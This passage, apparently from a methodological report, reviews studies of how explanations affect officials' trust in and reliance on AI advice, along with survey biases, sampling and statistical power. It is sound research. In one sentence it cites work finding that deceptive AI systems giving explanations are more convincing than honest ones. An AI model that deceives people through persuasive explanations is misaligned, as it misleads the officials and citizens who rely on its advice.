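These ratings reflected the AI's quality to some degree, averaging 2.97 out of 5 for accurate scores and 2.53 for inaccurate ones. Participants trusted a score less when it surprised them, and this accounted statistically for the whole effect of accuracy on trust. It accounted for less than half of accuracy's effect on how far they departed from the score. How well such a rating reflects the AI's accuracy therefore depends on the person's own judgement. An official who misjudges an applicant would be surprised by an accurate score and trust it less.

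### High ratings and wrong advice

Even a strong link between trust and reliance would not be reassuring if trusting people followed wrong advice as readily as right advice. Matschak and colleagues had 200 online participants decide whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time. Afterwards, participants rated the AI's competence on four items, each from 1 to 7.

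On average, the AI's answers led each participant to correct 0.6 wrong decisions and spoil 1.0 right ones, so participants would have done better without it. Those who rated the AI as more competent spoiled more right decisions (a correlation of 0.26) and also corrected more wrong ones (0.17). When the researchers adjusted for how transparent the AI seemed and how far participants held it responsible for the outcome, only the link between trust and spoiled decisions remained significant.

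Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance without helping people recognise when to rely on the AI. The two simple correlations are too similar to show a sharp difference between right and wrong advice, and the researchers did not randomise trust. But nothing in the results suggests that participants who trusted the AI more were better at choosing when to follow it.

### When ratings and behaviour move separately

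How an explanation affects people's ratings and behaviour is a separate question from whether the two are linked. In Spillner and colleagues' study, half of the participants saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. The explanation's effect on trust depended on when participants saw the prediction.

| Average trust (1 to 5) | No explanation | Explanation |
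|---|---|---|
| Saw the prediction at once | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Decided first, then saw the prediction | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Explanations lowered trust by 0.16 points in the first group and raised it by 0.14 in the second. These differences are small, but the contrast between them is statistically significant (p < 0.01). Researchers who tested only one procedure could have concluded that explanations raise trust, or that they lower it. An agency testing explanations should therefore present information in the order its officials see it at work. Explanations had no clear effect in either group on how often participants agreed with the AI or followed its wrong predictions.

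In a study by Hunsicker and colleagues, explanations changed participants' behaviour but not their trust ratings. Half of the participants saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had affected the score. The charts did not change how participants treated accurate scores, but participants who saw them stayed significantly closer to inaccurate ones.

People who saw the charts reported understanding the algorithm better than people who did not (3.04 out of 5, against 2.58), but they corrected its mistakes less. They could have used the charts to catch those mistakes. For example, one chart showed an applicant's final grade as a strong disadvantage, although the CV on the same page gave an above-average grade. An agency that monitored only trust ratings would have concluded that the charts were harmless.

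### Retired police officers and patrol areas

The predictive policing study by Mehrotra and colleagues is a rare test with people who have done the job. The researchers recruited 12 former Dutch police officers, aged 65 to 70, who had retired within the previous five years. Serving officers had hesitated to take part because of the debate about the AI Act.

In each of eight rounds, the retired officers read investigation notes, chose a hotspot for a patrol, saw a mock AI's choice and made a final decision. Some saw only the AI's choice. Others also saw an explanation as text, a visual display or a mixture of both. The explanation covered the AI's confidence, the main factors behind its choice and a similar past case. After each round, officers rated their trust from −100 (complete distrust) to +100 (complete trust).

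Trust averaged 61 with the mixed explanations and 41 across the other three versions, but the researchers saw no major differences between versions in how well officers' trust or reliance matched the AI's quality. On average, officers chose the correct hotspot in four of eight rounds. The researchers set the correct answers when they designed the study, since nobody can establish which patrol would have been best.

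Both results are very uncertain. If the researchers divided the retired officers evenly, the average of 61 comes from only about three people. The paper later calls this increase in trust significant but reports no significance test. The finding of no difference in calibration is just as uncertain, because a study with three officers per version, each making eight decisions, could easily miss a substantial benefit.

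In groups of three, one officer's prior scepticism can greatly lower the average trust rating, whatever the screen shows. Before the experiment, the officers rated their general trust in predictive policing at 7.2 out of 10 on average, but one rated it at 2. That officer saw no explanations, and wrote that using AI for predictive policing "is fundamentally wrong".

The researchers repeated the experiment with 180 online participants who had never worked for the police, 45 for each version. Explanations had no significant effect on their trust (p = 0.48) or on any measure of its calibration. This evidence is firmer than the evidence from the officers, but it comes from lay people. They knew less about AI and had less prior trust than the officers, so police experience may not explain why the results for trust differed.

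Comments from the lay participants also show how people can rely on an AI without trusting it. Twelve said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

### Fraud analysts and realistic tasks

Researchers have had to look outside government for a test with working professionals. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with three fraud analysts who review purchases for a large online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones. For the cases in between, analysts can approve the purchase, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

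The analysts reviewed 500 past purchases under each of seven conditions. The main results for five of those conditions follow. "Revenue lost" is the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions.

| What analysts saw | Sure of their decision | Rated the information as high quality | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
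| Purchase data | 12% | 43% | 79 | 77% | 9.5% |
| Data and risk score | 24% | 54% | 51 | 82% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 27% | 64% | 67 | 82% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% | 66 | 81% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME | 36% | 68% | 58 | 83% | 11.6% |

The risk score made analysts much faster and more accurate. Adding explanations raised their ratings further, but slowed them down and did not significantly improve their decisions. Analysts were most confident with LIME, which also had the highest losses, though the differences in losses could be due to chance. If explanations had really made analysts more certain, analysts should have escalated fewer purchases, but they escalated 2.2% with the score alone and between 2.6% and 3.2% with explanations, which is not a significant change.

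The analysts' ratings were about their own decisions and the information they had, not their trust in the model. The analysts also always saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice may have raised their confidence. Practice cannot fully explain the increase, because confidence fell again when the researchers showed meaningless explanations at the end of the experiment.

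An earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, with the same retailer and analysts, had led to quite different conclusions. In that study, the risk score made analysts faster but much less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. An agency that read it would have had good reason to buy explanations.

Amarasinghe and colleagues made the task more realistic than it had been in the earlier study. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% instead of using equal numbers of honest and fraudulent purchases, and they restored analysts' usual option of escalating a case. They also used larger samples.

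The new study also scored decisions by money lost instead of the number of mistakes. Approving a fraudulent purchase counted as a loss of three times its value, and rejecting an honest one as a loss of 0.8 times its value. Accuracy can be badly misleading here because an analyst who approved every purchase would have let through every fraud and still been right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table.

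The researchers changed so much at once that nobody can tell which change reversed the result, and with only three analysts, some of the difference may be due to chance. The comparison is still a reason for caution in public agencies, whose cases are often just as unbalanced. For example, an experiment could include an artificially high share of serious child abuse or benefit fraud reports, and officials who expect one case in two to be serious will treat a warning differently from those who expect one in seven.

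Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a common laboratory exercise, in which people use explanations to predict an AI's output, with a task in which people make the decision themselves with the AI's help. Success in the exercise did not predict whether explanations would help in the decision task, and people's opinions of the explanations did not predict their performance. Much of the later work on reliance measures responds to findings like these.

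### Ratings for empty explanations

Ratings would still be useful if people rated good explanations higher than empty ones, and the fraud analysts did so when the difference was obvious. In the last two conditions, the software listed either randomly chosen inputs or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Analysts were less confident than with real explanations, and rated the available information even lower than when they had seen only the purchase data. Yet their decisions were about as good as with real explanations, with losses of 9.0% and 9.7% in the two conditions.

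Plausible but empty explanations are harder to spot. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged the size of a model's error. All of them saw the model's inputs, a SHAP explanation and performance statistics. Some also read a language model's account of the case, and others read an account it had written about a different case.

| Text shown | Correct judgements | Average confidence |
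|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written about this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written about a different case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither text significantly improved accuracy. The genuine text raised confidence (p = 0.002), while the mismatched text's effect on confidence fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). The difference between the two texts was not significant (p = 0.12), but the experiment was not precise enough to show that they work equally well. Much of the gain in confidence apparently comes from simply having a fluent text. The sentence about the warehouse worker's "outdated skills" could raise an official's confidence even if it described somebody else.

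Members of the public also respond to the mere presence of an explanation. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), by Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, describes two experiments in which 717 and 1,005 citizens used a mock version of a Dutch police website for reporting online fraud. Every participant received the same recommendation and then decided whether to file a report, according to an early abstract, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021).

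The first experiment compared an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the reasons for the recommendation, and a combination of the two. All three raised trust and made citizens more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers suggest that citizens may value the effort a government makes to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. Trust ratings and behaviour changed in the same direction, unlike in several of the other experiments. But because the recommendation never varied, the experiment cannot show whether citizens would have trusted a bad recommendation just as much. Citizens were also deciding about their own report, whereas officials decide about other people.

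When trust ratings rise after any kind of explanation, people's decisions may have improved too. In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), 213 online participants adjusted the settings of a simulated egg cooker with suggestions from an AI. Each participant cooked three eggs without explanations and then three with them, shown as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. The share of perfect eggs rose from 29% to 54%. Trust rose too, and the format made no significant difference to either result.

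All three formats gave useful guidance on which settings to change, so participants had good reason to trust the AI more. Their success rate almost doubled, but their total score on Körber's 19-item questionnaire rose only from 58.6 to 61.2, or about 0.14 points per item. Some of the improvement in success rate may have come from practice, because the eggs without explanations always came first.

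Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident still, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Overestimating accuracy is more dangerous when an explanation is misleading, and such explanations can be very persuasive, as the title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) indicates.

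### When explanations helped

Steyvers and colleagues also changed the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, so that an explanation sounded uncertain when that confidence was low. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This improves calibration across cases, but only if the model's internal confidence is a good guide to whether its answers are right.

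In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) report a benefit from a new kind of explanation, the interval counterfactual. It gives a range, such as "between 2 and 6 months", instead of a single value, such as the 5 months of unemployment in the warehouse worker's case. The 236 online participants estimated house prices with an AI's help and saw interval counterfactuals, ordinary ones, a list of important features or no explanation.

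People with interval counterfactuals made significantly better estimates than those without explanations. Later, when they could set the price themselves or let the AI do it, they chose the AI more often. That was generally sensible, because participants tended to make larger errors on their own. The study shows that explanations can help, but it doesn't show that trust ratings would have revealed this, because the researchers measured only the choice and did not collect ratings.

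When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, interval counterfactuals no longer increased reliance on the AI. Participants in every group then chose the AI in most cases, presumably because they knew too little to judge for themselves. The explanations also did not help participants predict the AI's estimates for other houses. The paper describes interval counterfactuals as superior to the other types of explanation, but only the comparison with no explanation was statistically significant.

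The gain may have come mostly from closer agreement with a more accurate AI, as it did in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues (2026). When an AI is clearly better than the people it advises, anything that makes them follow it more will improve their decisions, even an empty explanation. Where officials know more than the model, as the Swiss caseworkers did when they forecast unemployment, an agency can expect following the model more to make decisions worse.

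Matschak and colleagues' results suggest how explanations might help even when an AI is unreliable. Among participants with similar trust in the AI and similar views of who was responsible, those who found it more transparent were less likely to adopt its wrong answers. But participants who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and to see it as more responsible for the result, and both were associated with adopting more wrong answers. Overall, the harm outweighed the benefit. The researchers propose reminding people that the final decision is theirs and warning them that explanations are approximations, but they did not test either measure.

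### What ratings can still explain

Researchers who use trust ratings can argue that a weak correlation between ratings and reliance in these experiments does not show that the ratings failed to measure trust, because Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that is only one of several influences on reliance.

The reply is sound within limits, and some of the findings support it. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who felt they knew little about the subject reported lower trust but relied on the AI just as much as others did, so their unease did not show in their behaviour. In an office, such people might welcome training or support a proposal to drop the system. Spillner and colleagues recommend that developers focus on behaviour if they mainly want good joint decisions, and also ask about perceptions if they care whether people find the system acceptable.

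Ratings can also help explain why an official rejects recommendations. The retired officer who rated predictive policing at 2 out of 10 objected to the whole idea of training a machine to do police work, so a better explanation of a hotspot would not have answered the objection. Decision records alone would show only that the officer had rejected some recommendations, and the agency might respond by spending money on new displays.

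To show that oversight has improved, researchers need to measure how officials respond to correct and incorrect AI advice, not just whether they give higher trust ratings.

Collecting both kinds of data can also reveal obstacles like those in Allegheny, where some workers followed a score they distrusted, and in Estonia, where consultants trusted a system but rarely used its output with clients.

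## How survey questions and settings distort the answers

A trust rating depends partly on how researchers ask for it. The counsellor might give the same software a 4 or a 5 depending on the wording of the question, the question before it and whether she thinks her manager will see her answer. If counsellors with and without explanations all answer half a point too high in an experiment, the difference between the two groups is still right. But the comparison is misleading if a distortion affects one group or one explanation method more than another.

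Researchers who study trust have demonstrated some distortions directly. The evidence for other distortions comes from general survey research or psychology, so their effect on officials' ratings of AI could be larger or smaller than the effects found there.

### Leading statements and the name of the system

An official who has doubts about an AI's advice has to disagree with the survey statement "I trust that the AI gives good advice" to express them. Questions can convey the asker's beliefs, as Posten and Steinmetz (2022) note in *Who's a yea-sayer?*, a study of people's tendency to agree with survey questions. Leading statements like this one therefore probably raise trust scores, though this evidence comes from general survey research.

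A more neutral question would be "How much do you trust or distrust this prediction?", with answers from complete distrust to complete trust. But this wording treats distrust as the opposite of trust, and factor analyses of Jian's scale cast doubt on that. The question would also be untested, and Kohn et al. (2021) describe novice researchers' use of unvalidated measures as a troubling tendency.

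The name of the system also affects ratings. In a trust experiment reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) had lay people read about software that either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or evaluated a call-centre employee. For each task, the descriptions were identical except for the software's name, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model".

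Depending on the name, average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 out of 7 for the evaluation and from 4.60 to 5.28 for the maintenance jobs. No name raised trust for every task, and "sophisticated statistical model" got the highest ratings for the evaluation but the lowest for the maintenance jobs. The name had no significant effect on a seven-item scale of procedural justice, perhaps because effects on different items cancelled out, which could not happen with the single question used to measure trust.

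Researchers can avoid most of this problem by using the name officials use at work and keeping it the same in every version. Langer and colleagues suggest that concrete information, such as the system's accuracy, may also weaken the name's effect. But telling officials the accuracy could change the trust researchers want to measure.

### Questions that confuse the explanation with the system

When Newen and colleagues adapted a trust scale to explanations, one item became "I mistrust the decisions of the explanation". An explanation makes no decisions, so participants had to guess whether the item referred to the model or the display. If the counsellor is sure that the attribution describes the model faithfully but thinks the prediction is wrong, she could reasonably give a high or a low answer, and the researchers could not tell whether she was rating the model or the display.

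Most studies avoid this confusion by asking only about the model. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 comparative studies, 17 of which included explanations. Fifteen of the 21 evaluated how trustworthy people found the model, but only three of the 17 evaluated how trustworthy people found the explanation. A finding that "explanations increase trust" therefore usually means that they increase trust in the model, which is undesirable if the model is poor.

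The remedy is to ask separate questions about each thing that officials might trust. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) used three items for the AI's predictions, three for its confidence scores and three for its overall capability. An agency could add three about whether the explanation shows what the model really used. This makes the questionnaire longer, and officials who see several similar blocks may start to repeat their answers. The study's nine items were all positive statements, such as "I trust the AI's predictions", so they share the weakness of leading statements.

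Rewording a scale can change what it measures, but keeping the original wording doesn't guarantee that it measures what it is meant to. According to an expert review of Jian's scale in the HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires about human-robot interaction, the scale's developers tested single words and then turned them into statements without reporting how. It is unclear whether they ever tested the statements.

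### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. In World Values Survey data from 76,523 people in 51 countries, Posten and Steinmetz found that people who trusted others more also agreed more with 144 questions on varied topics (a correlation of 0.25). Part of this could reflect real differences of opinion, but they found the same tendency in personality questionnaires. A generally trusting official could therefore score higher on a scale with only positive items partly because she agrees more readily.

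Negative items reduce the bias in the trust score when a respondent adds one point to every answer, for example by answering 6 instead of 5 to Jian's seven trust items and 4 instead of 3 to the five distrust items.

| | Normal answers | One point added |
|---|---|---|
| Each trust item | 5 | 6 |
| Each distrust item | 3 | 4 |
| Each distrust item after reverse scoring | 5 | 4 |
| Mean of the seven trust items | 5.00 | 6.00 |
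| Mean of all twelve items | 5.00 | 5.17 |

If a respondent rates every item one point higher, the mean score on an all-positive scale rises by one point. On the twelve-item scale, seven item scores rise by one point and five reverse-scored ones fall by one, so the mean rises by only (7 − 5) ÷ 12 = 0.17. With six items of each kind, the mean would not change.

This protection can also introduce errors, because some people overlook that an item is negative. Scharowski and colleagues guarded against careless answers with items that told participants which answer to pick, and they excluded anyone who picked another. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) also objects to combining trust and distrust in one score.

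But reporting trust and distrust separately brings the bias back, because the respondent's trust and distrust scores would each rise by a full point. Researchers who report both scores can also check the difference between them, which is 2 in both columns of the example. If officials in one office score higher on both trust and distrust than officials in another, they may have more mixed feelings about the AI, or they may just use higher numbers.

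The layout of the answers also has a small effect. According to MeasuringU's *Survey Respondents Prefer the Left Side of a Rating Scale*, a summary of general survey research, agreement rises slightly when "agree" is on the left, though researchers are unlikely to detect this with fewer than about 100 people per group. Using the same layout for everyone keeps the effect from distorting comparisons.

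### The order of the items

In Jian's scale, the five distrust items come before the seven trust items. Considering whether the software is deceptive and harmful might make an official more suspicious and lower her trust ratings. Or, if she has just denied that it is deceptive, she might feel she ought to call it trustworthy.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the scale skews answers towards positive ratings. Question order is one possible cause, since an official who has denied the earlier statements may want her later answers to be consistent. The researchers found at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered, so many published averages may be too high. Comparisons within those studies are safer because everyone answered the same scale.

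Researchers can give each official the items in a random order, but their results are then less comparable with those 100 reports. If order affects the answers, randomizing it also adds differences between individuals that have nothing to do with trust, which is a problem in an office with only 30 counsellors. Researchers can at least measure the size of the effect by using two fixed orders, one starting with the distrust items and the other with the trust items.

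### Unfair comparisons between explanation methods

The order of the explanations can also affect ratings. Suppose counsellors trust attributions and counterfactuals equally, but rate whichever they see second 0.3 points higher because the task has become familiar. If everyone sees the attribution first, counsellors will appear to trust the counterfactual more, by 0.3 points. Showing each order to half the counsellors cancels out this effect in the average ratings.

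Alternating the order doesn't remove the bias when one order affects ratings more than the other. A detailed attribution might make the counterfactual that follows seem incomplete and lower its rating by 0.4 points, while the reverse order changes nothing. With half the counsellors in each order, the counterfactual would still score 0.2 points too low on average. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first explanation each counsellor saw, but this discards half the ratings and means comparing different people.

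Differences in content can be just as misleading. In the warehouse worker's case, the attribution gives the average risk of 15%, and the counterfactual does not. Counsellors might trust the attribution more only because that figure helps them judge the 71%. In the review by Sperrle and colleagues, information content was the aspect of explanations that studies used most often in their designs, in nine of the 17. To test whether the method itself matters, researchers should put the average risk on both screens. A third group that sees only the extra facts would show how much those facts contribute.

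Matching the length and visual polish of the explanations also makes the comparison fairer, but it makes the displays less realistic. Counterfactuals are naturally short, and an agency would not install one that researchers had padded to match an attribution. An agency that only wants to choose between two finished products should test them as they are, but should not conclude from the result that one method is better in general.

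Finally, one explanation method may be shown with easier cases, which the AI more often gets right. For example, counsellors might rate right predictions 5.5 and wrong ones 3.5, whatever the explanation. If 80% of the predictions shown with attributions are right but only 60% of those shown with counterfactuals are, the average ratings will be 5.1 and 4.7. Attributions will then seem to increase trust by 0.4 points, although the type of explanation has no effect on the ratings.

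Researchers can accidentally test attributions and counterfactuals on different cases, for example if software finds no plausible counterfactual for some cases and they leave those out of the counterfactual set. Using the same cases for both methods solves this. A counsellor who sees a case twice may remember it, so researchers usually need two groups. One group sees cases 1 to 10 with attributions and 11 to 20 with counterfactuals, and the other sees the reverse.

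### What officials think the survey is for

An official who sees a new explanation and then a page of questions about trust can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. She may then rate the explanation higher to be helpful, or lower because she opposes the system. This problem, long known to psychologists, is worse when each person sees the screen both with and without the explanation, because the contrast reveals the purpose of the study.

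Researchers can show each official only one version, or include an explanation with no useful content. If the empty explanation raises ratings as much as the real one, the information in the real one did not cause the rise. Both remedies require more participants, and using an empty explanation requires researchers to mislead officials and tell them afterwards. It also helps if the people asking the questions did not build the display.

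Fear of an employer can raise or lower the trust that workers report. In Allegheny County, where managers discussed how often staff overrode high scores, a worker might overstate her trust to avoid seeming uncooperative. In an agency that prides itself on independent judgement, she might understate it. Survey researchers call this social desirability bias. The civil servants who took the teacher survey after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal may have shown it too.

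Anonymous answers reduce the fear, but then researchers can't link a person's ratings to her decisions, which they need to do to check calibration. An outside researcher can link the two with a code that the agency never sees. In a small office, the results must also leave out details that would identify someone, such as the answers of the only supervisor with 20 years' experience.

For a sensitive yes-or-no question, a coin can protect each official. Researchers might ask whether she has followed a score against her own judgement. She tosses the coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands on heads and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. A "yes" then reveals nothing certain about her, but researchers can still estimate the true share:

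share of "yes" answers = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

If 70% say yes, the true share is about 40%. With 100 officials, this estimate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 10 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Officials also have to believe that the method protects them.

### When to ask

Trust changes as people see an AI succeed and fail, and a single rating at the end or an average over the session can hide those changes. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed 30 patients with help from a simulated AI. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

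Asking officials whether they trust the AI after every case may change the behaviour researchers want to observe. The question reminds the official that the AI could be wrong, so she may check the next prediction more carefully than she would at work. Or she may follow it because she has just said she trusts the AI. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* warns that the full 12-item scale interrupts people's work with an AI and may influence that work.

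In two general psychology experiments reported in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (Double and Birney, 2019), online participants solved reasoning puzzles. After each puzzle, some rated their confidence, while others answered an irrelevant question about coloured squares. Rating confidence had no effect on performance on average. In the first experiment, however, people who had expected to do well did better if they rated their confidence. In the second, people who had expected to do badly did worse if they rated their confidence.

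Asking how "likely" an answer was to be correct, instead of how "confident" participants were, seemed to remove the effect, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant. The "likely" ratings also matched participants' performance less closely than the "confident" ratings did (a correlation of 0.44, against 0.68).

A direct test with trust questions is more reassuring. For *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) had 149 people classify patterns of shapes with an AI's help, varying the length of a trust questionnaire and whether participants filled it in before the first or the second block of tasks. Neither affected how often participants agreed with the AI or how long they took. The study could have missed a small effect, and one questionnaire before a block is a much weaker intervention than a question after every case.

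Researchers can test whether repeated trust questions affect officials' decisions by having a random half of the officials rate their trust only at the end. If both halves make similar decisions, the repeated questions probably did little harm. Researchers can also ask less often, but asking after a random quarter of the cases gives only five ratings per official in a 20-case session. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people can rate their trust whenever they choose, which helps to show what changed it. But if a busy counsellor gives no rating, researchers cannot tell whether her trust stayed the same or she forgot to rate it.

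Ratings can also be collected too early, before officials have seen the model make a mistake. After three predictions from a model that is right 75% of the time, about 42% of officials will have seen no mistakes (0.75³). With a model that is right 90% of the time, about 73% will have seen none. Officials who have seen no mistakes have the same evidence about either model, so researchers cannot tell from their ratings whether they would lower their trust to match the weaker model's accuracy. The same problem arises when officials never learn the outcomes, however long they use the system.

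In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people rated their trust after each of 40 memory tasks. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, significantly affected how they adjusted their ratings. A session should therefore include both right and wrong predictions, with outcomes, before the rating that researchers intend to analyse. Researchers should also vary the order of the cases, so that the last one isn't always a mistake and the latest result doesn't push everyone's rating the same way.

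### Translation and comparisons between groups

Even an accurate translation can change a questionnaire. Dutch uses "betrouwbaar" for both "reliable" and "dependable", and "vertrouwen" for both "trust" and "confidence", so two distinct English items can become nearly identical in Dutch. An item's meaning can also vary between jobs, as with the item about security in Jian's scale.

Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying trust give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. We can describe an item with a simple equation:

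answer = starting point + slope × underlying trust

Researchers can compare two groups' average scores only if the items form the same factors in both groups, with the same slopes and starting points. Suppose three of seven trust items have a starting point one point higher for police officers than for caseworkers. Officers who trust the system as much as caseworkers do would then score 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 points higher. That gap is larger than the 0.38 points by which Dutch officers trusted congruent advice more than incongruent advice. If both groups averaged 4.5, the officers would trust the system less than the caseworkers.

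Comparisons of change are distorted when groups differ in slope, meaning how much their scores rise for each unit of underlying trust. If the slope is 1 for officers and 0.5 for caseworkers, an explanation that raises underlying trust by 0.6 in both groups will raise their scores by 0.6 and 0.3, so it will look half as effective for caseworkers. Unequal starting points alone would not cause this error, because they cancel out when researchers measure each group's change from its own baseline.

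Sun and colleagues note that researchers have not consistently tested many trust scales for invariance. Agreement bias is one possible reason groups with equal trust might score differently. Posten and Steinmetz cite general survey research that found more of this bias in collectivist cultures and in countries where people accept large differences in power.

Translating a questionnaire back into the original language catches mistranslated words, but not differences in the standards respondents use when they answer. Researchers can instead write a scale for one language from the start. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* describes an initial pool of 21 items based on theory and existing scales, seven each on performance, process and purpose. Such a scale may suit its users better, but its scores cannot be compared directly with scores from an English scale.

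Testing invariance usually takes hundreds of people in each group. A check that needs fewer people is to have both groups rate the same described system, for example one that is right in seven out of ten cases. If officers give it 5.0 and caseworkers give it 4.4, a similar gap in their ratings of their own systems may only reflect how the two groups use the scale. The check is valid only if both groups should trust the described system equally. That may not be true, because an officer deciding whom to stop might reasonably demand more accuracy than a caseworker deciding whom to call first.

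## Sampling officials and analysing their ratings

Few agencies can supply the hundreds of officials needed to test whether two groups use a trust scale the same way. Officials are also busy, and researchers usually have to reach them through their employer. These constraints affect who answers, how small an effect researchers can detect and how they should analyse the ratings.

### Who agrees to take part

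Four contact persons forwarded the police survey by Selten and colleagues to officers in their departments. Of about 400 invited, 152 responded and 124 completed at least one scenario. The researchers call this sample representative, partly because its average age was close to that of the Dutch police (47.9 years in the sample, 45.2 in the force) and its share of women was roughly similar (25% in the sample, 34.7% in the force). But officers of the same age can have very different opinions of AI, and more than two-thirds of those invited did not complete any scenario.

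Suppose half of 400 officers would rate their trust in a system at 5.5 and half at 4.0, an average of 4.75. If 90 of the trusting officers answer the survey but only 34 of the sceptical ones do, the average of their ratings will be about 5.1. That error is nearly as large as the effect of congruent advice in the police experiment.

Self-selection does less harm in an experiment, because random assignment gives each group a similar mix of trusting and sceptical people. The comparison between groups is then fair for those who took part, but it could still mislead an agency if explanations affect sceptics differently and most sceptics stayed away.

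Researchers can reduce selection bias by inviting everyone on the staff list, so that managers don't choose the participants, and by asking the agency to count the session as working time. They can also compare participants with non-participants on something more relevant than age, such as how often each group overrides the system.

Researchers can also recruit officials without going through their employer. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) recruited 214 Chinese civil servants through a commercial survey platform, which paid them for taking part. Officials recruited this way have less reason to worry about what a manager will think. But they work in many departments with different software, and researchers can't link their answers to decisions at work. This kind of sample is better for studying officials in general than for studying one office's system.

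### When other people can stand in for officials

Lu, Wang and Xu (2022), in *Who can serve as the proxy for public employees in public administration*, gave the same scenarios to Chinese public officials, undergraduates, master's students in public administration and online participants. The scenarios varied how much a client deserved help and whether the situation was stressful. Deservingness affected decisions similarly in all four groups, but the effect of stress differed between groups. Lu and colleagues advise caution in substituting other participants for officials when a scenario requires professional expertise.

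Trust in algorithms can differ in the same way. In the Dutch experiments about dismissing a teacher, only the civil servants were clearly less willing to follow an algorithm than to follow human consultants, so an agency that had tested only citizens would have missed its own staff's wariness.

Online participants are good enough for finding confusing wording or checking that people notice the difference between two displays. They can also reveal general effects of how people read and answer, such as higher ratings for whichever explanation comes second. They can't show how much an agency's staff trust its system, partly because they seldom know the work, whereas a counsellor reading about a jobseeker does. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an online study of how people interpret AI explanations, 81% of participants were less than moderately familiar with applying for a credit limit, the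 subject of the task.

Retired officials know the work but are no longer accountable for it. Most of the 12 retired officers in the study by Mehrotra and colleagues had held senior posts, and only two had heard of or used AI in predictive policing. Such participants can judge whether a patrol scenario is realistic, but their answers are weaker evidence of how a junior officer would treat the software during a night shift.

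Researchers often claim more than their samples support. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies of AI explanations and found that 68% drew conclusions about people or users in general, or without limits of time and context. If such a study concludes that "explanations increase trust", an agency has a reason to test its own display but can't assume it will get the same result.

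### How many officials a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If each official gives one rating and the researchers use the usual 5% threshold for significance, comparing two groups takes about this many people:

officials per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference to detect)²

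In the police experiment, trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that value, the formula gives the following numbers.

| Difference in trust (1 to 7) | Officials per group |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 141 |
| 0.2 | 565 |
| 0.13 (the estimated effect of explanations on the police officers) | 1,340 |

Only 15 of the 126 purely quantitative studies that Peters and Carman reviewed reported a power calculation. Researchers who do one often assume a "medium" effect, which in a comparison of two groups is half a standard deviation, or 0.6 points here. Mehrotra and colleagues' online study and *Explanation Navigator* both used this assumption and arrived at about 45 and 53 people per group, respectively. An explanation's effect on officials could easily be smaller than medium.

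Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 30 officials per group, a difference must be at least 0.6 points to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2 points, every significant result will be at least three times that size.

Testing whether an explanation works better in one situation than in another takes even more people. If the difference between the two effects is as large as the average effect, researchers need about four times as many participants to detect the difference as to detect the average effect.

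Peters and Carman accept limited availability of participants as a justification for a small sample. Researchers with access to only 30 counsellors should therefore say so and state in advance the smallest effect they could detect.

### Why 960 ratings may count as 253

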